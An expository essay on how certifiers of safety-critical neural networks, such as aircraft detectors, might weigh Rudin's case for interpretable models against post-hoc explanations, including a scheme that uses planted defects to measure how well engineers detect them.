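Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black-box models and build interpretable ones instead. A simple explanation of a complex model has to differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it everywhere would be the model itself. Users cannot tell from the explanation where it differs. With an interpretable model, the certifier can read the procedure that produces the decision.

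Rudin criticises saliency maps for showing which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In an example that Cima and colleagues reproduce, one map shows which parts of a photograph of a husky support the class "husky", and another shows which parts support "flute". Both highlight much the same parts of the dog, so a map that highlights sensible parts of an image does not imply that the network's reasoning is sensible.

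Rudin and her colleagues have also developed alternatives. One produces a short list of if-then rules that a person can apply by hand. The list can still contain a shortcut, such as "if there is snow, answer wolf", but a certifier would find it by reading the rules. The other is a neural network that compares each input with learned prototypes that people can inspect. Cima and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because the part that makes the comparison is still a neural network that nobody can follow step by step.

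The main objection to Rudin's proposal is that interpretable models may not perform well enough. Cima and colleagues exclude them from their analysis, assuming that simpler models could not reach the performance their applications require. That assumption is plausible for finding distant aircraft in a camera image, where the inputs are hundreds of thousands of pixels without individual meaning and a rule about one pixel would be no easier to understand than a model weight. It is much less obviously true for a system that recommends an altitude from a few measurements such as weight, wind and temperature.

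A certifier could therefore ask the applicant to test the assumption by training an interpretable model for the same task and reporting the difference in performance. If the difference is small, the applicant needs a good reason to submit the opaque model. If it is large, refusing the neural network also carries a safety risk, because an accurate traffic detector might prevent collisions that a simpler one would not. Formally proved explanations could eventually offer an alternative, but they do not yet work for networks as large as these detectors need.

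When only a neural network performs well enough, there is a reasonable case for keeping post-hoc explanations as supporting material. They cost less than collecting new data and sometimes reveal shortcuts no one thought to test for. Rudin's argument does not count against this use, because an explanation can point engineers to a real defect without accurately describing the whole model.

An applicant can best present explanations as a record of a search for defects. The file would state how the applicant chose the models, images and methods, how many explanations the engineers examined, what looked suspicious, and what the follow-up tests found. A certifier can learn from such a record even if the search found nothing, if the applicant also planted known defects in comparable models and reports how many the same engineers detected without being told which models contained them. Suppose they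 found 18 of 20 and raised a false alarm on 2 of 20 sound models. A clean result would then be about 9 times as likely from a sound model as from one with a defect of that kind, though this estimate is rough with so few models. If they found only 6 of 20, with the same number of false alarms, a clean result would be only about 1.3 times as likely from a sound model, and the certifier could disregard it.
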